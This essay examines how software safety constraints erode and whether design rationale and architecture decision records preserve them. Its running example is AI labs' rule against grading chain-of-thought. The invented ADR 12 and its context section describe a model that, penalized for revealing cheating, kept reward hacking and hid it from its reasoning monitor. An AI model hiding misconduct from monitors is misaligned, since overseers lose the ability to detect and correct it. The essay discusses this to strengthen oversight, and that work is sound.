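*Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study at a national space research centre, is more relevant to safety because it concerns knowledge of past failures. Six of the ten participants said that developers joined and left teams frequently, taking this knowledge with them. One said that "every six months someone will join and someone will leave". Senior engineers lacked the time to write down much of what they had learned, and what they did write was scattered across several platforms, where colleagues struggled to find anything useful. The centre therefore had trouble with both of the first two conditions, and lower turnover would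 have solved only part of the problem. Ten people at one organisation can't show how common this is, but it is striking that it happens in a field where failures are so expensive.

### Security protections that disappear

The closest evidence on safety constraints comes from *security tactics*, which are reusable design decisions for resisting, detecting or recovering from attacks. One example is checking that a user has permission before showing a file. In *An Empirical Study of Tactical Vulnerabilities*, Santos, Tarrit and colleagues examined 1,780 security flaws reported up to January 2016 in the open-source projects Chromium (the basis of Google's Chrome browser), PHP (a programming language) and Thunderbird (an email program).

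About 41% of the flaws (721) were tied to a security tactic that was missing, unsuitable or badly implemented. The share was 42.5% in Chromium, 38.7% in PHP and 38.2% in Thunderbird. All three projects had adopted many security tactics, so choosing a sound design had not been enough.

Of the 721 flaws, 121 came from including vulnerable third-party code, 106 of them in Chromium. Many others may have been there since the code was first written. The 41% figure therefore doesn't measure the share caused by erosion.

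The Thunderbird flaw CVE-2012-4192 was clearly a silent drop. Browsers and email programs follow the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one website from reading another site's data. As in the Debian case, the developers were making a sensible repair to an unrelated defect when they removed the calls to the functions that checked this.

A flaw in Chromium, CVE-2015-1236, looks similar in the code but has a different history. Its developers misunderstood what should happen when a page requested audio from another site, so their code never called the procedure that checks origins. An attacker could read the audio and send it elsewhere. Santos and colleagues list both flaws under the same root cause, the missing call to that procedure. This category helps someone repairing the code, but it doesn't show how many of these flaws involved a protection that had once worked.

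An earlier study of the same data, *Understanding Software Vulnerabilities Related to Architectural Security Tactics* by Santos, Peruma and colleagues, did examine change over time by comparing the yearly numbers of tactic-related flaws and other flaws. The two rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.77 in Chromium, 0.58 in PHP and 0.95 in Thunderbird. In Chromium and Thunderbird, both kinds became less common after 2012.

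The study gives no sign that tactic-related flaws make up a growing share of all flaws as a system ages, which one might expect if security designs steadily eroded. But this is weak evidence against erosion, because the yearly counts use the date a flaw was reported, and the flaw may have been there for years. A burst of interest from security researchers would also raise the counts of tactic-related and other flaws together. Santos and colleagues could not explain why the two counts followed the same trend, and called for studies that follow tactic-related flaws over time.

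Fixing a tactic-related flaw changed an average of about five files in Chromium, four in Thunderbird and two in PHP. These counts did not differ significantly from those for other flaws. A protection can thus fail without much change to the structure of a system containing millions of lines of code, so a metric that tracks the health of the whole architecture could easily miss the failure.

Newer tools might make the missing studies easier. *A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery* (2026) describes a method that combines a language model with code search and program analysis to locate the code that implements a security design. On 100 examples from 93 codebases, it averaged 0.84 on two of its three measures and 0.66 on the third. Researchers could run a similar method on successive versions of a system to look for protections that disappear, though they would still have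 to work out whether each removal was deliberate.

### How far this applies to AI labs

Most of these studies concern structural rules about which modules may use which others. The rule against grading a model's chain of thought doesn't fit this category well, because it restricts what a transcript contains when it reaches the grader. A tool that checks only which modules use which others would accept both code that removes the reasoning before grading and code that leaves it in. A lab could make the rule structural, and so checkable with existing tools, by storing the reasoning in a separate module and forbidding reward code from using it.

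Another difference is that OpenStack's code reviews are public. This let outsiders count the ignored warnings, which they can't do for an AI lab's training code.

The likely causes also differ in speed. Erosion can build up for years before anyone notices an effect, and knowledge vaporization through turnover takes time too. Only about four months passed between Anthropic's change of practice and the release of Opus 4.6, which is a short time for a company to forget its reasons. Redwood left open the possibility that some people building training environments had never heard of the rule, which fits the timing better. Practitioners in the study by Li and colleagues described a similar problem, mentioning a disconnection between architects and developers ten times, slightly more often than knowledge vaporization. In some cases, the people who set the rules did not follow what happened in the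 code, and in others the people writing the code had no part in the design.

The Thunderbird flaw is the closest parallel to a lab's accident, but Anthropic did not make clear whether an engineer had removed a working protection, as in Thunderbird, or whether the protection had never covered those environments, as in Chromium. A note beside the code might have helped in the first case, but in the second there may have been no line of code to attach it to.

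A lab could find out by taking one constraint and checking whether it held in each past version of its training code. OpenAI did part of this when it ran its detector on past training.

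## Do engineers write down their reasons, and does it help those who come later?

Most of the studies that attribute erosion to lost knowledge trace the loss to missing or incomplete documentation. Researchers have been proposing ways to write more down since 1970, and most engineers agree that they should write more down. There is much less evidence on whether a written reason helps the person who has to change the system years later.

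### Three ways to record a decision

In *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, Sutcliffe and Ryan (1997) asked a group of about twelve software designers from one company to sketch a safety device to prevent a gas jet from causing explosions. The designers considered controlling the gas with software alone, with hardware interlocks alone (physical mechanisms that block a dangerous action whatever the software does), or with both. Software looked cheaper, though some designers disputed that, and it might suffer brief memory faults. Engineers can record such a discussion in at least three ways.

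The oldest is the *issue-based information system*, or IBIS, which Kunz and Rittel proposed in 1970. Rittel believed that no objective test could show when a problem was closed or who was right in a disagreement, so designers had to use their judgement. The record is therefore a network of issues, the answers that the designers chose or rejected, and the arguments for and against each answer (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, 1991). Under the issue "What should control the gas?", one answer would be "software alone". One designer could attach the argument that software is cheaper, and another an objection. IBIS keeps the whole debate, including the parts that did not affect the decision. It began on paper, and in the late 1980s Conklin and Begeman built gIBIS, a program that displays the network as linked notes.

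*Questions, options and criteria* (QOC) is tidier. MacLean and colleagues designed it to present only the reasoning that justifies the finished design. Each question has several options, and lines connect the options to the criteria for judging them. A solid line means the option does well on the criterion, and a dotted line means it does badly. When the gas jet designers used QOC, they linked software negatively to the criterion that the device must not have transient memory problems and positively to low cost, but those lines don't show that the group argued about the cost.

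A plain structured note has a few fixed headings with ordinary sentences under them. If the designers had chosen interlocks, their note might read: "Decision: hardware interlocks. Rejected: software alone, because a memory fault could leave the gas flowing. Assumption: the interlock still works in a power cut." The architecture decision record is a popular note of this kind.

To protect a safety constraint, the most useful thing to record is the rejected option and why it was rejected. An engineer who later thinks of replacing the interlocks with a cheaper program needs to know that somebody already considered this and saw a danger. All three methods can preserve this information, and the plain note needs only one sentence to do so.

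The more elaborate methods took a lot of effort to use. The designers in Sutcliffe and Ryan's study had about twenty minutes of teaching, then worked on a problem as a group for fifteen minutes. They spent 31% of their remarks on the QOC notation, more than on any other topic, and 24% on alternative designs. They argued, for example, over whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. Some of this was surely because the method was new to them. But the six who filled in a feedback form rated QOC fairly easy to learn, at an average of 5 out of 7, and gave it only 3 for usefulness in their own field.

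Eight months later, Sutcliffe and Ryan asked the designers again, and seven replied. None had used QOC since or expected to. Five said they had lacked the opportunity, and management had not encouraged its use. The designers mostly added features to existing packages or produced new versions, which seldom required a new choice between designs. Buckingham Shum (1995) had already noticed a similar mismatch between laying out competing options and developing a single complex idea in depth.

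This matters for safety because silent drops can happen during this sort of routine work. Roeckx edited OpenSSL to silence warnings. He wasn't choosing between designs, so he probably wouldn't have thought to use a method for comparing options.

The makers of gIBIS were disappointed too. In *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking*, Conklin, Selvin and colleagues (2003) recalled expecting design teams to record their own issues and decisions during meetings once the software was easy enough. But many users found that splitting their ideas into small labelled notes interrupted their thinking, and they found the resulting structure hard to change. A trial at the computer company NCR had limited success, enough to encourage the launch of a commercial product called QuestMap. A few organisations used it seriously for a long time, but it eventually failed in the market.

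QuestMap allowed the same note to appear in several maps. This would have been useful for recording the reasons behind safety decisions, because a reason that applied to five parts of a system could have appeared in the maps for all five. Most users didn't understand the feature and never used it. The exceptions were Selvin and Sierhuis, who later co-wrote the retrospective.

### What architects say they record

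Far more engineers keep ordinary documents than argument maps. Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues (2008), in *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale*, asked software designers what they write down and why. They invited 171 contacts, who forwarded the invitation to about 376 others. Of the 127 people who responded, 81 gave complete answers and had enough experience to be included. They had worked in the industry for 17 years on average, and about two thirds lived in Australia or New Zealand.

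Sixty-nine of the 81 respondents (85%) rated rationale as important for justifying their design choices, choosing 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. About 63% said they documented their rationale completely, a figure that probably also combines the top two points. Their answers about particular kinds of reason were less impressive. The table gives the percentage who chose 4 or 5 for each kind.

| Kind of reason | Important | Often used | Often documented |
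|---|---|---|---|
| Design constraints | 87.6 | 87.6 | 82.7 |
| Assumptions | 74.0 | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| Benefits of the design | 90.1 | 85.3 | 69.1 |
| Complexity | 71.6 | 70.3 | 50.6 |
| Trade-offs between alternatives | 64.2 | 64.2 | 49.4 |
| Certainty that the design will work | 85.2 | 85.2 | 46.9 |
| Cost | 77.7 | 69.1 | 45.7 |
| Certainty that the team can build it | 76.5 | 76.5 | 39.5 |
| Weaknesses of the design | 61.7 | 55.6 | 35.8 |

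The architects were much more likely to record a design's strengths than its weaknesses. Tang and colleagues suspected a general preference for good news. That seems plausible, since architects often have to persuade managers to accept their designs. But a design's weaknesses are often the reason it needs a safety constraint. One weakness of OpenSSL's random number generator was that all seed material entered through a single line, and Roeckx needed a note about that.

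Sixty-five of the 81 usually considered other designs before choosing one, but only 35 usually wrote down the ones they rejected, and 11 never did. In the gas jet example, a later engineer would often learn that the device used interlocks and that they worked well, but not that anyone had considered and rejected software.

More architects often documented assumptions than often used them in their reasoning, which is a pleasant surprise. Documented assumptions help people check whether a reason is still current. If the note beside the infusion pump's volume limit gives the strength of the drug, a pharmacist or engineer can see that the limit needs to change when the strength does.

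The high figure for constraints is less encouraging than it looks because the questionnaire did not separate rules that prevent harm from other business and technical limits. Those limits include budget ceilings, which somebody will certainly write down.

The survey also covered why people leave reasons out. Of the 81 respondents, 49 blamed a lack of time or budget, 34 said no standard or requirement obliged them to record reasons, and 24 lacked a suitable tool. Only 8 thought recording reasons was not useful, and 4 were unaware of any need for it, so a campaign to persuade engineers that rationale matters would mostly reach people who already agree. One respondent left reasons out to avoid "a design-review loop that never ends". Writing down the rejected options does let reviewers reopen them, which is tiresome for most decisions but is a good reason to record them for safety decisions.

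Tang and colleagues relied on what people said about themselves and did not inspect any documents, so they could not tell whether another designer would have understood the reasons without help. Only about one in seven of the people invited gave a usable response. Those who care about documentation were probably more likely to respond, so the real rates may well be lower.

The respondents also worked mostly on high-level design. Overall system design was a main task for 86% of them, and detailed program design for only 36%. A safety constraint may depend on a choice that no architect sees, such as which fields of a transcript a function passes to a grader.

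### Better decisions now and better maintenance later

Writing down the reason for a decision can improve the decision, because the designer has to think it through. It can also help someone who changes the system later. The decision can improve even if nobody reads the record again, so evidence of better decisions is poor evidence that records help later engineers.

De Jong, Van Der Werf and colleagues (2019) tested the first benefit in *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture*. They developed the Rationale Capture Cycle, a method that helps architects record their reasons while they design. In a controlled experiment with 10 experienced architects, the group that used the method did better than the control group on the measures of design quality. Better rationale was also strongly correlated with better designs across the experiment.

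With only ten participants, one or two unusually good architects could have made much of the difference. The correlation could also arise because good architects tend to explain themselves well. Even if the effect is real, the architects could have deleted their notes at the end of the day and still kept their better designs. The experiment is a decent reason to make people explain their decisions, but it doesn't show whether a safety constraint from one of those designs would survive the next ten years of changes.

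Karsenty's *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents* (1996) addresses more directly whether recorded reasons help later engineers. It examined whether such records answered the questions of designers working with somebody else's mechanical engineering design. The designers had documents describing both the solution and the reasons for it. The best-known result is that the documents answered 41% of the questions, but later authors disagree about which questions this figure refers to.

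Horner and Atwood (2006), in *Design Rationale*, report that questions about the reasons for the design were by far the most common kind, and that only 41% of them were answered by the documents, even though explaining reasons was the documents' main purpose. Sutcliffe and Ryan instead describe the 41% as a share of all the designers' questions. In their account, the documents answered questions about the reasons for decisions and the possible choices, but were not enough for the rest, which included questions about the properties of interfaces and how the device carried out its functions. If so, the documents may have explained reasons quite well and fallen short on matters that a drawing or a manual should cover.

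Both percentages could be correct only by coincidence. Horner and Atwood also list causes for the shortfall, such as analysts failing to record a question, an option or a criterion. These could plausibly explain unanswered questions about reasons, which slightly favours their version, but neither percentage is a sound basis for a strong conclusion.

Even the more favorable figure overstates how well a record protects a constraint. The designers in Karsenty's study had the documents and were asking questions about the design, whereas an engineer tidying up a file may not know there is anything to ask. If that engineer came across the relevant record half the time, and the record contained the answer to 41% of questions about reasons, the engineer would get an answer about one time in five.

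Researchers could test this more directly by giving two groups of programmers the same system, with a safety constraint somewhere in the code, and asking them for a change that seems unrelated to it. Only one group would have the recorded reason for the constraint. The researchers would then count how many people in each group broke it. Counting answered questions is a step towards this, but a programmer can read a good answer and still break the constraint in another file.

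Burge observed in *Design rationale* (2008) that many rationale projects, perhaps most, had received little or no empirical evaluation, and that after more than 30 years it was still unclear whether the benefits justified the cost. A later review, *Software architecture knowledge management approaches and their support for knowledge management activities* by Weinreich and Groher (2016), covered 56 approaches described in 115 studies. Most of the approaches focused on using knowledge that had already been captured, which was also the activity with the best evidence. Weinreich and Groher considered it an unsolved problem how to capture knowledge efficiently and how to maintain it over the long term. These two problems correspond closely to the conditions that a reason must be recorded and still current.

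In the winter of 2012–13, Rost, Naab and colleagues (2014) surveyed 147 practitioners for *Software Architecture Documentation for Developers*. Developers were the largest group, and most participants worked in Germany or Brazil. Only 109 answered the questions about existing architecture documentation, because the others had none to work with. The documents were often out of date after changes to the requirements or the code. They also tended to be written for all readers at once, so a developer with a particular task had to look for the relevant part. Participants wanted better ways to search and navigate.

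Rost and colleagues asked about architecture documents in general, and reasons may last longer than descriptions. One change to the system can make a module diagram wrong, but the reason for seeding OpenSSL's generator never went out of date. However, readers don't judge the two separately. One architect in Tang's survey had little enthusiasm for past rationale because they had so often seen documentation lag behind the system that they distrusted it. An outdated diagram can therefore leave a safety constraint unprotected, even if the paragraph explaining the constraint is still correct.

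### Who pays for the record

The main objection to recording reasons is that a designer with a deadline has to stop and write for the benefit of someone else, who may join the company five years later. Horner and Atwood borrowed this argument from Jonathan Grudin, who studied software for groups and warned against systems in which some people do the work and others get the benefit. The designer also can't find out whether a note will ever be useful, only that the program has stored it.

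Making the record easier to write may not solve the problem, because it can move the work to the reader. Free text takes little effort to write but is harder to search than a structured record. If searching takes too much effort, people stop doing it, and then designers see even less point in writing.

Some omissions are deliberate. Horner and Atwood point out that designers may keep quiet about reasons that somebody could use against them, and that people who work around official procedures may not want to document doing so. This is a problem for safety because a workaround is often what a later engineer most needs to know about. Suppose an engineer at an AI lab lets a grader read the chain of thought for one week to debug it. A note about this would help whoever has to undo the change, but it would also show that the engineer broke a rule.

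Horner and Atwood concluded that research should concentrate on improving designs, and that less permanent forms of communication were part of the answer. This is bad advice for safety constraints, though it may be good advice for design in general. A conversation works only while somebody still knows the reason and the person making the change asks the right question. Even someone who asks can get the wrong answer, as Debian's maintainer did.

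The gIBIS researchers tried to make the benefit of recording immediate, because Conklin and colleagues had concluded from QuestMap that long-term value alone would not keep people doing it. In their later approach, Compendium, a trained facilitator builds the map during the meeting and projects it on a screen. The designers hardly have to learn the notation, and they get a clearer discussion right away. However, the facilitator's time costs money, and the method only covers decisions discussed in a meeting, which leaves out small changes such as deleting one line of code.

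Another response is to write rough notes during the work and organise them later, which avoids interrupting the designer mid-task. Researchers call this *incremental formalization*. But lack of time was the most common barrier in Tang's survey, and engineers can easily keep putting off the organising. For a safety constraint, a rough note in the right place is probably more useful than a well-organised database.

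### Reasons that travel with the code

Programmers who use version control systems such as Git write a message with each change, or *commit*. Recording the reason for the change there takes very little extra effort, because they have to write something anyway, usually while the reason is still fresh. An engineer who is about to edit a line can look up the commit that last changed it and read the message, even if they don't know that a design document exists.

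However, a commit message explains why somebody made a change, and the next engineer may need to know something else. Debian's changelog served the same purpose as a commit message, and Roeckx's honest entry about the OpenSSL edit could help anyone who later wondered why Debian's version differed from the original. But before making the edit, Roeckx needed to know why the line was there. The programmer who wrote the line would have had to explain, in a message or a comment, what depended on it.

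Engineers may also fail to find the reason in the commit history. If somebody has since moved or reindented the line, Git may point to that commit, whose message might be "clean up formatting". The engineer then has to search further back, and will only do so if they suspect there is something to find. Code that was never written has no commit, so if a training environment never removed the reasoning before grading, its author would find no message about that missing step.

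People don't normally update an old commit message when circumstances change, which is reasonable because the message is a dated record of what somebody thought at the time. So commit messages are a good way to record reasons and a fairly good way to find them later, but they do little to keep reasons current and don't enforce anything. A language model can now draft the message, but it may have no information about the danger if the programmer never mentioned it.

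The most convincing answer to the objection that recording reasons takes too much time is to record only those whose loss could create a lot of work. Suppose a note takes ten minutes to write and has a 1% chance of ever preventing a mistake. It is worth writing if the mistake would take more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, to fix. Many design decisions fall below that threshold and can go undocumented, but safety constraints are usually far above it. Replacing every key that Debian's weakened random number generator had produced, for example, took far more than 17 hours of work.

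The engineer who writes the note still spends the ten minutes, while the people whose keys are at risk get most of the benefit. An employer can correct this by requiring the note, which would also address the 34 architects' complaint that they had no standard to follow. Requiring a written reason for every decision would be unworkable, but a team could do so for a short list of safety constraints.

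Knowing which lines of code belong on the list is harder. OpenSSL's developers surely knew that keys must be unpredictable, but they still left the crucial line unexplained. It therefore makes sense to start from the harm, find the lines that prevent it, and put a note beside each one. In OpenSSL the note could have read, "All seed material enters here. Without this line, keys are guessable." Anyone reading the diff of Roeckx's patch would probably have seen the note too.

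## Do architecture decision records hold up over time?

A note beside one line of code could have protected OpenSSL's random number generator. But the rule against grading a model's chain of thought applies to every training environment, including future ones, so the reason for it needs to be recorded separately. Many software teams would put it in an *architecture decision record* (ADR), a short file that sets out one decision with its context and consequences.

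Michael Nygard proposed the architecture decision record format in a 2011 Cognitect blog post, *Documenting Architecture Decisions*. He was concerned about newcomers who find an old decision and can't tell why the team made it. They can blindly accept it, although circumstances may have changed, or reverse it and do damage without realising. If the decision enforced a safety constraint, reversing it without knowing why it was made removes the constraint without anyone noticing.

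Nygard's ADR has five parts. The title is a number and a short noun phrase. The context describes the pressures on the decision in neutral language, and the decision begins "We will". The consequences include bad effects as well as good ones. The status is "proposed" or "accepted" at first, and may later become "deprecated" or "superseded". The record is a page or two long, and the team keeps it in the same repository as the code.

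When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and adds a reference to the new one. Suppose ADR 9 records the choice of a database and ADR 31 records a switch to another. Someone who opens ADR 9 sees that ADR 31 has replaced it and can still read the team's original reasons.

Nygard did not forbid editing an accepted record, and he preferred small documents partly because they have some chance of being updated. TechTarget's later *4 best practices for creating architecture decision records* is stricter. It treats approved records as permanent and recommends a new record whenever something changes. The stricter rule makes sense because an edit can replace the original reason with one thought of afterwards. Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that a reader can't tell a reason written down later from a rationalisation. Git keeps the earlier wording,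 but people will look for it only if they suspect an edit.

### Do teams keep writing them?

The main evidence on adoption comes from Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023), in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*. They searched public GitHub repositories for text files that contained the word "decision" and had a path suggesting design documents. After removing false positives by hand, they found 921 repositories with at least one ADR. That is very few of GitHub's many millions, though the number was growing every year. Most of the 921 used Nygard's template.

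About half of the 921 repositories contained only one to five ADRs. Buchgeher and colleagues thought these teams had tried ADRs without definitely adopting them, and *Context Matters* (2026) suggests that many abandoned them after a pilot. Some surely did, but a small project may make only a few decisions worth recording. The 921 repositories held about 5,800 ADRs, or roughly six each, while the 166 larger and busier projects that Su, Bakhtin and colleagues selected from the same sample for *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) averaged about eleven. Five records could also be enough for safety if they covered the constraints that mattered.

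Teams that used ADRs more systematically had two or more people writing them over a longer period. This is encouraging because a practice that depends on one enthusiast ends when that person leaves.

Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, examined the same 921 repositories to see who wrote the records and whether the records were associated with better projects. They compared features such as how long the records were and how often people updated them with measures including code smells and the time taken to resolve issues. The correlations were mostly small, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped ADRs would improve a project generally. But they are little evidence about whether ADRs preserve safety constraints, since a project can have tidy code and still have lost an important rule.

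Santana Junior and colleagues also found that about 63% of the ADRs had the status "accepted", or an equivalent, from the start, which they saw as bypassing the deliberation that ADRs should capture. This may be less serious than it sounds, because a team can argue about a decision in a meeting and afterwards write a record that explains what they rejected and why. Whether these records did so matters more than their first status.

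*Architecture Decision Records in Practice* (Ahmeti, Linder and colleagues, 2024) describes how two teams at a Swedish engineering and consulting company started using ADRs. The researchers worked for three months with the teams, whose system served the company's 19,000 employees. They interviewed seven people, ran a workshop, and agreed guidelines with the teams. For example, another developer had to review each ADR, and commit messages had to refer to the relevant ones. The researchers then spent four weeks at the company collecting data.

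Six people answered a survey before the change and nine answered one after it. On a four-point scale, average agreement that the team had clear guidelines for documenting decisions rose from 2 to 2.9, and satisfaction with the documentation rose from 2.5 to 3.1. Seven of the nine said they had used the records. One developer liked no longer having to remember decisions.

These are good results for the first few weeks, but enthusiasm is highest then, and the researchers had helped introduce the practice they were evaluating. The study was too short to show whether ADRs helped new colleagues learn the system. It also did not show whether anyone would still find and follow a record after its author had left.

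ADRs therefore meet the first condition, that somebody recorded the reason, when a team keeps writing them and recognises which decisions need one. Recognising those decisions is hard, and an architect at the Swedish company struggled to tell them from "normal maintenance". *Lore* (2026), a proposal for storing reasons in commit messages, argues that ADRs miss the far more numerous decisions about how individual functions work. OpenSSL's intake line fits that argument, because few programmers would have written an ADR about a line that mixed seed material into a pool.

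These studies do not show whether AI labs use ADRs for safety decisions. The GitHub samples cover only public code, and a lab would probably keep such records with its private training code. Some technology companies have described using ADRs for other purposes. GitHub's mobile team recommends them in *Why Write ADRs* for decisions about its iPhone and Android apps. An experience report published by Agile Alliance describes an IBM team that began using ADRs while building what became the Watson Discovery Service, because it was moving fast in an unfamiliar field and had made many decisions in isolation. An AI lab with several teams writing training environments might well have the same problem.

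### An ADR for the rule against CoT grading

A lab that followed Nygard's template might write this record, which is invented:

> ADR 12: Chain of thought excluded from reward
>
> Context: Our monitors read models' reasoning to catch reward hacking. In an OpenAI experiment, a model was penalized when its reasoning revealed cheating. It kept cheating and hid it from the monitor. Graders may score more accurately if they see the reasoning, so teams will be tempted to include it.
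>
> Decision: We will remove the chain of thought from every transcript before any reward code receives it.
>
> Status: Accepted, 2 March 2026.
>
> Consequences: The reasoning remains useful as evidence. Some graders will be less accurate. We will have to detect some bad behaviour from actions and outputs alone.

This is already much better than an unexplained line of code. The consequences include a drawback, so an engineer whose grader performs badly can see that the lab expected this and accepted it. The survey by Tang and colleagues suggests that many engineers would leave the drawback out unless prompted.

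But the template has no separate place for the options the team rejected. The Swedish teams asked for such a section and got one. A safety record needs a few other additions too:

| Addition | Entry for ADR 12 |
|---|---|
| Rejected options | Showing graders the reasoning and telling them to ignore it, because they might not. Allowing a small amount of exposure, because nobody knows how much is harmless. |
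| Hazard | A model learns to hide misconduct from the people and programs monitoring it. |
| Scope | All reinforcement learning, including office tasks, computer use and environments bought from suppliers. Using monitors to decide which environments to repair needs a separate decision. |
| Reopen if | The lab stops relying on reasoning as evidence, or models start doing much of their reasoning in their visible answers. |
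| Owner | The head of training infrastructure, who must approve any exception. |
| Check | A test that puts a marker in the reasoning and fails if the marker reaches the reward code. |

Listing the hazard separately, instead of under "context" with every other pressure on the decision, makes it easier to check whether the danger still exists. Stating the scope prevents engineers from overlooking rules that apply to their work. An engineer who works on spreadsheets might otherwise assume that a rule about reward hacking concerns only coding tasks.

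Some of these additions are older than the ADR. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) describes an earlier template by Tyree and Akerman that set out assumptions explicitly. Nygard's lighter format became popular because it was easier to adopt, though it works less well for complicated decisions.

The template in *Markdown Any Decision Records* (MADR), a more detailed variant of the ADR, also has optional fields for who made the decision, who gave advice and the date of the last update. Those names show who took part, but a lab also needs to know who is responsible now. ADR 12 therefore gives a job title, which still applies when someone new takes the job. Brandes similarly criticizes ADRs and older rationale notations for having no place to record the authority behind a decision, its limits or how to challenge it.

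According to ozimmer.ch (2022), version 3.0 of MADR added an optional "Confirmation" section, where a team explains how it will check that it has carried out the decision. MADR's developers recorded their choice of that word in an ADR, *Use “Confirmation” as Heading*. They rejected "verification" because it often implies a formal tool, and they wanted to allow informal checks. Allowing informal checks is sensible for most decisions, but for a safety constraint, a link to a test is much better than "ask a colleague to look."

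Every extra field makes the record slower to write. *Architecture Decision Record*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, calls brevity the most important consideration. In *One Size Fits All?*, Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026) compared five templates, then had 33 software engineering students try the best two. Nygard's template got a better overall score than MADR. The score included how quickly students could write a record and whether they would recommend the template, and gave the least weight to comprehension, defined as being able to identify the essential fields. The experiment is some evidence that people prefer a short form, but it did not test which form would help an engineer years later. A team could reasonably use Nygard's five parts for ordinary decisions and the longer version for its few safety constraints.

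Making the fields compulsory wouldn't guarantee useful answers. Brandes tested this with a program that checks decision records against a set format. It rejected every record with a required field missing, but accepted one in which the fields for the claim, rule, scope, limits and route for a challenge were all empty. Somebody has to read the record and judge whether its reasons make sense.

### When a new engineer adds an environment

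Suppose an engineer joins the lab six months later and has to build an environment in which a model repairs spreadsheets. In her first week she reads the ADRs, as Nygard intended. He reported that the six to ten developers who had joined projects with ADRs all appreciated the context, but his team had been using the format for only about three months. The new engineer reads ADR 12 among dozens of other decisions, before she has ever written a grader, so she may not remember it when she needs it.

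Suppose an engineer creates a new environment by copying an existing one. If the copy calls a shared function that removes the reasoning, her environment follows the ADR's rule whether or not she remembers it.

But the spreadsheet program may produce transcripts in an unusual format, so she has to write her own code to send them to the grader. Nothing in her new file points to ADR 12, and adding an environment feels like routine work, so she never opens the record, and the grader receives the full transcript.

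The record may not even be in the repository she is using. Ahmeti and colleagues found that developers preferred to keep documentation beside the code it described, but that decisions affecting several services needed to be visible to everyone. One developer noted that people may store a record locally because they don't realise their decision affects other services. If a lab keeps ADR 12 with its main training code, a team that builds environments in another repository could easily miss it.

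The ADR is most useful when an engineer has used the shared function and her grader then gives strange scores. She opens the function to see what the grader receives and finds the comment "Removes reasoning on purpose. See ADR 12." The comment stops her from deleting the line, and in the ADR she finds the argument against her next idea, which is to include the reasoning and tell the grader to ignore it.

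ADRs therefore meet the second condition only when something in the engineer's ordinary work leads the engineer to them. The lab could put a reference to ADR 12 in the file that people copy to start a new environment and in the error message of any test that enforces the rule.

Those references can break when files move. Su and colleagues took a list of ADR files from January 2022 and looked for 1,235 of them more than three years later. Only 980 were still at the same path. Teams had moved, renamed or deleted the rest, about one in five. In 23 of the 132 projects, none of the listed files remained in place, which suggests that some teams had moved a whole folder. A reference to "ADR 12" would survive such a move better than a link to the file, because ADR numbers never change in Nygard's scheme.

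### When decisions change

An ADR's status changes only if somebody remembers to change it, and many teams seem casual about this. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, collected 1,060 ADRs from 36 repositories. Of these, 283, more than a quarter, had no status that their program could read, and only 66 had been superseded. Most of the decisions may have been good ones that lasted, but some teams probably changed the code and left the old record marked "accepted".

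Replacing a decision properly can also leave other records out of date. Sandulu and colleagues call an earlier decision a *premise* of a later one if reversing the first would force the team to review the second. For example, the team behind a British government publishing tool decided in ADR 2 to keep a local data store, and in ADR 9 to save every revision of a document in the application's database. ADR 9 depends on ADR 2 but never mentions it.

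In a sample of 60 decisions, 16 of the 58 premises whose type the annotators agreed on had no such mention. A lab could have the same problem. Suppose ADR 20 allows it to release a model if a monitor finds nothing alarming in the model's reasoning, and ADR 20 depends on ADR 12. If the lab later reverses ADR 12 and nobody thinks of ADR 20, it will keep releasing models based on monitor findings that the reversal has made unreliable.

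Sandulu and colleagues found only two or three accepted records that had become outdated in this way. One still relied on a storage key format that a later ADR had replaced. The low number is mildly reassuring, but they checked only 30 of the 66 cases for dependent records that had no written link, and they could examine only reversals that a team had recorded. A team that forgets to write the new ADR is probably also more likely to forget the decisions that depended on the old one.

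Language models could help with the search. Given a decision and a list of up to 40 earlier ones, a fairly small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, found about 85% of the premises, and about 68% of its suggestions were correct. Two Claude models supplied the reference answers, so these figures partly measure agreement between AI systems. Checking a wrong suggestion takes an engineer a few minutes, which is worthwhile when the suggested record concerns safety.

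This kind of search starts only when somebody reverses a decision. But the assumptions behind ADR 12 could fail without a reversal, for example if a new model does most of its thinking in its visible answers. The "Reopen if" entry covers this case, but the owner has to reread it when each new model arrives. So an ADR meets the third condition only as long as somebody has the job of checking it.

### Does the code still follow the decision?

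An ADR cannot stop a change by itself, so the fourth condition depends entirely on what the team attaches to the ADR. *Prefer archunit for architectural decisions*, an ADR from a small software project, explains that developers can miss or ignore a written record, and that they may eventually remove an automatic rule they don't understand. The project therefore writes decisions as automatic rules where possible and includes the reason in each one.

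It is hard to measure how often teams break their recorded decisions, and Su and colleagues observed that researchers had paid little attention to detecting such violations. Their own study comes close to measuring this. They had a language model compare 1,317 decisions from 109 projects with each project's code, and three other models then checked its answers. Of the models' labels, 58.2% were "compliant", 17.1% were "not compliant", and the rest were for decisions that could not be judged from the code.

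The models labeled about one in six decisions "not compliant", but that label also covers cases where a team didn't break or silently drop a decision. The models used it when they saw no trace of a decision in the code, so it includes plans that a team never carried out. Su and colleagues also included decisions whose status was "proposed" or "WIP" (work in progress), and a team may have abandoned some decisions deliberately without updating the record.

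The main model applied these labels correctly to 91% of a sample of 305 decisions that people checked by hand. It did worse at recognising when the question could not be answered from the code. Across all four models, the largest group of errors involved infrastructure and deployment.

The method could also miss violations, because the models saw only the five pieces of code that looked most relevant to each decision. Five pieces may be enough to confirm that a project uses a particular database. But for ADR 12, the models might see five environments that remove the reasoning and answer "compliant", even though the spreadsheet environment still sends full transcripts to its grader.

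## Do safety cases stay true when the system changes?

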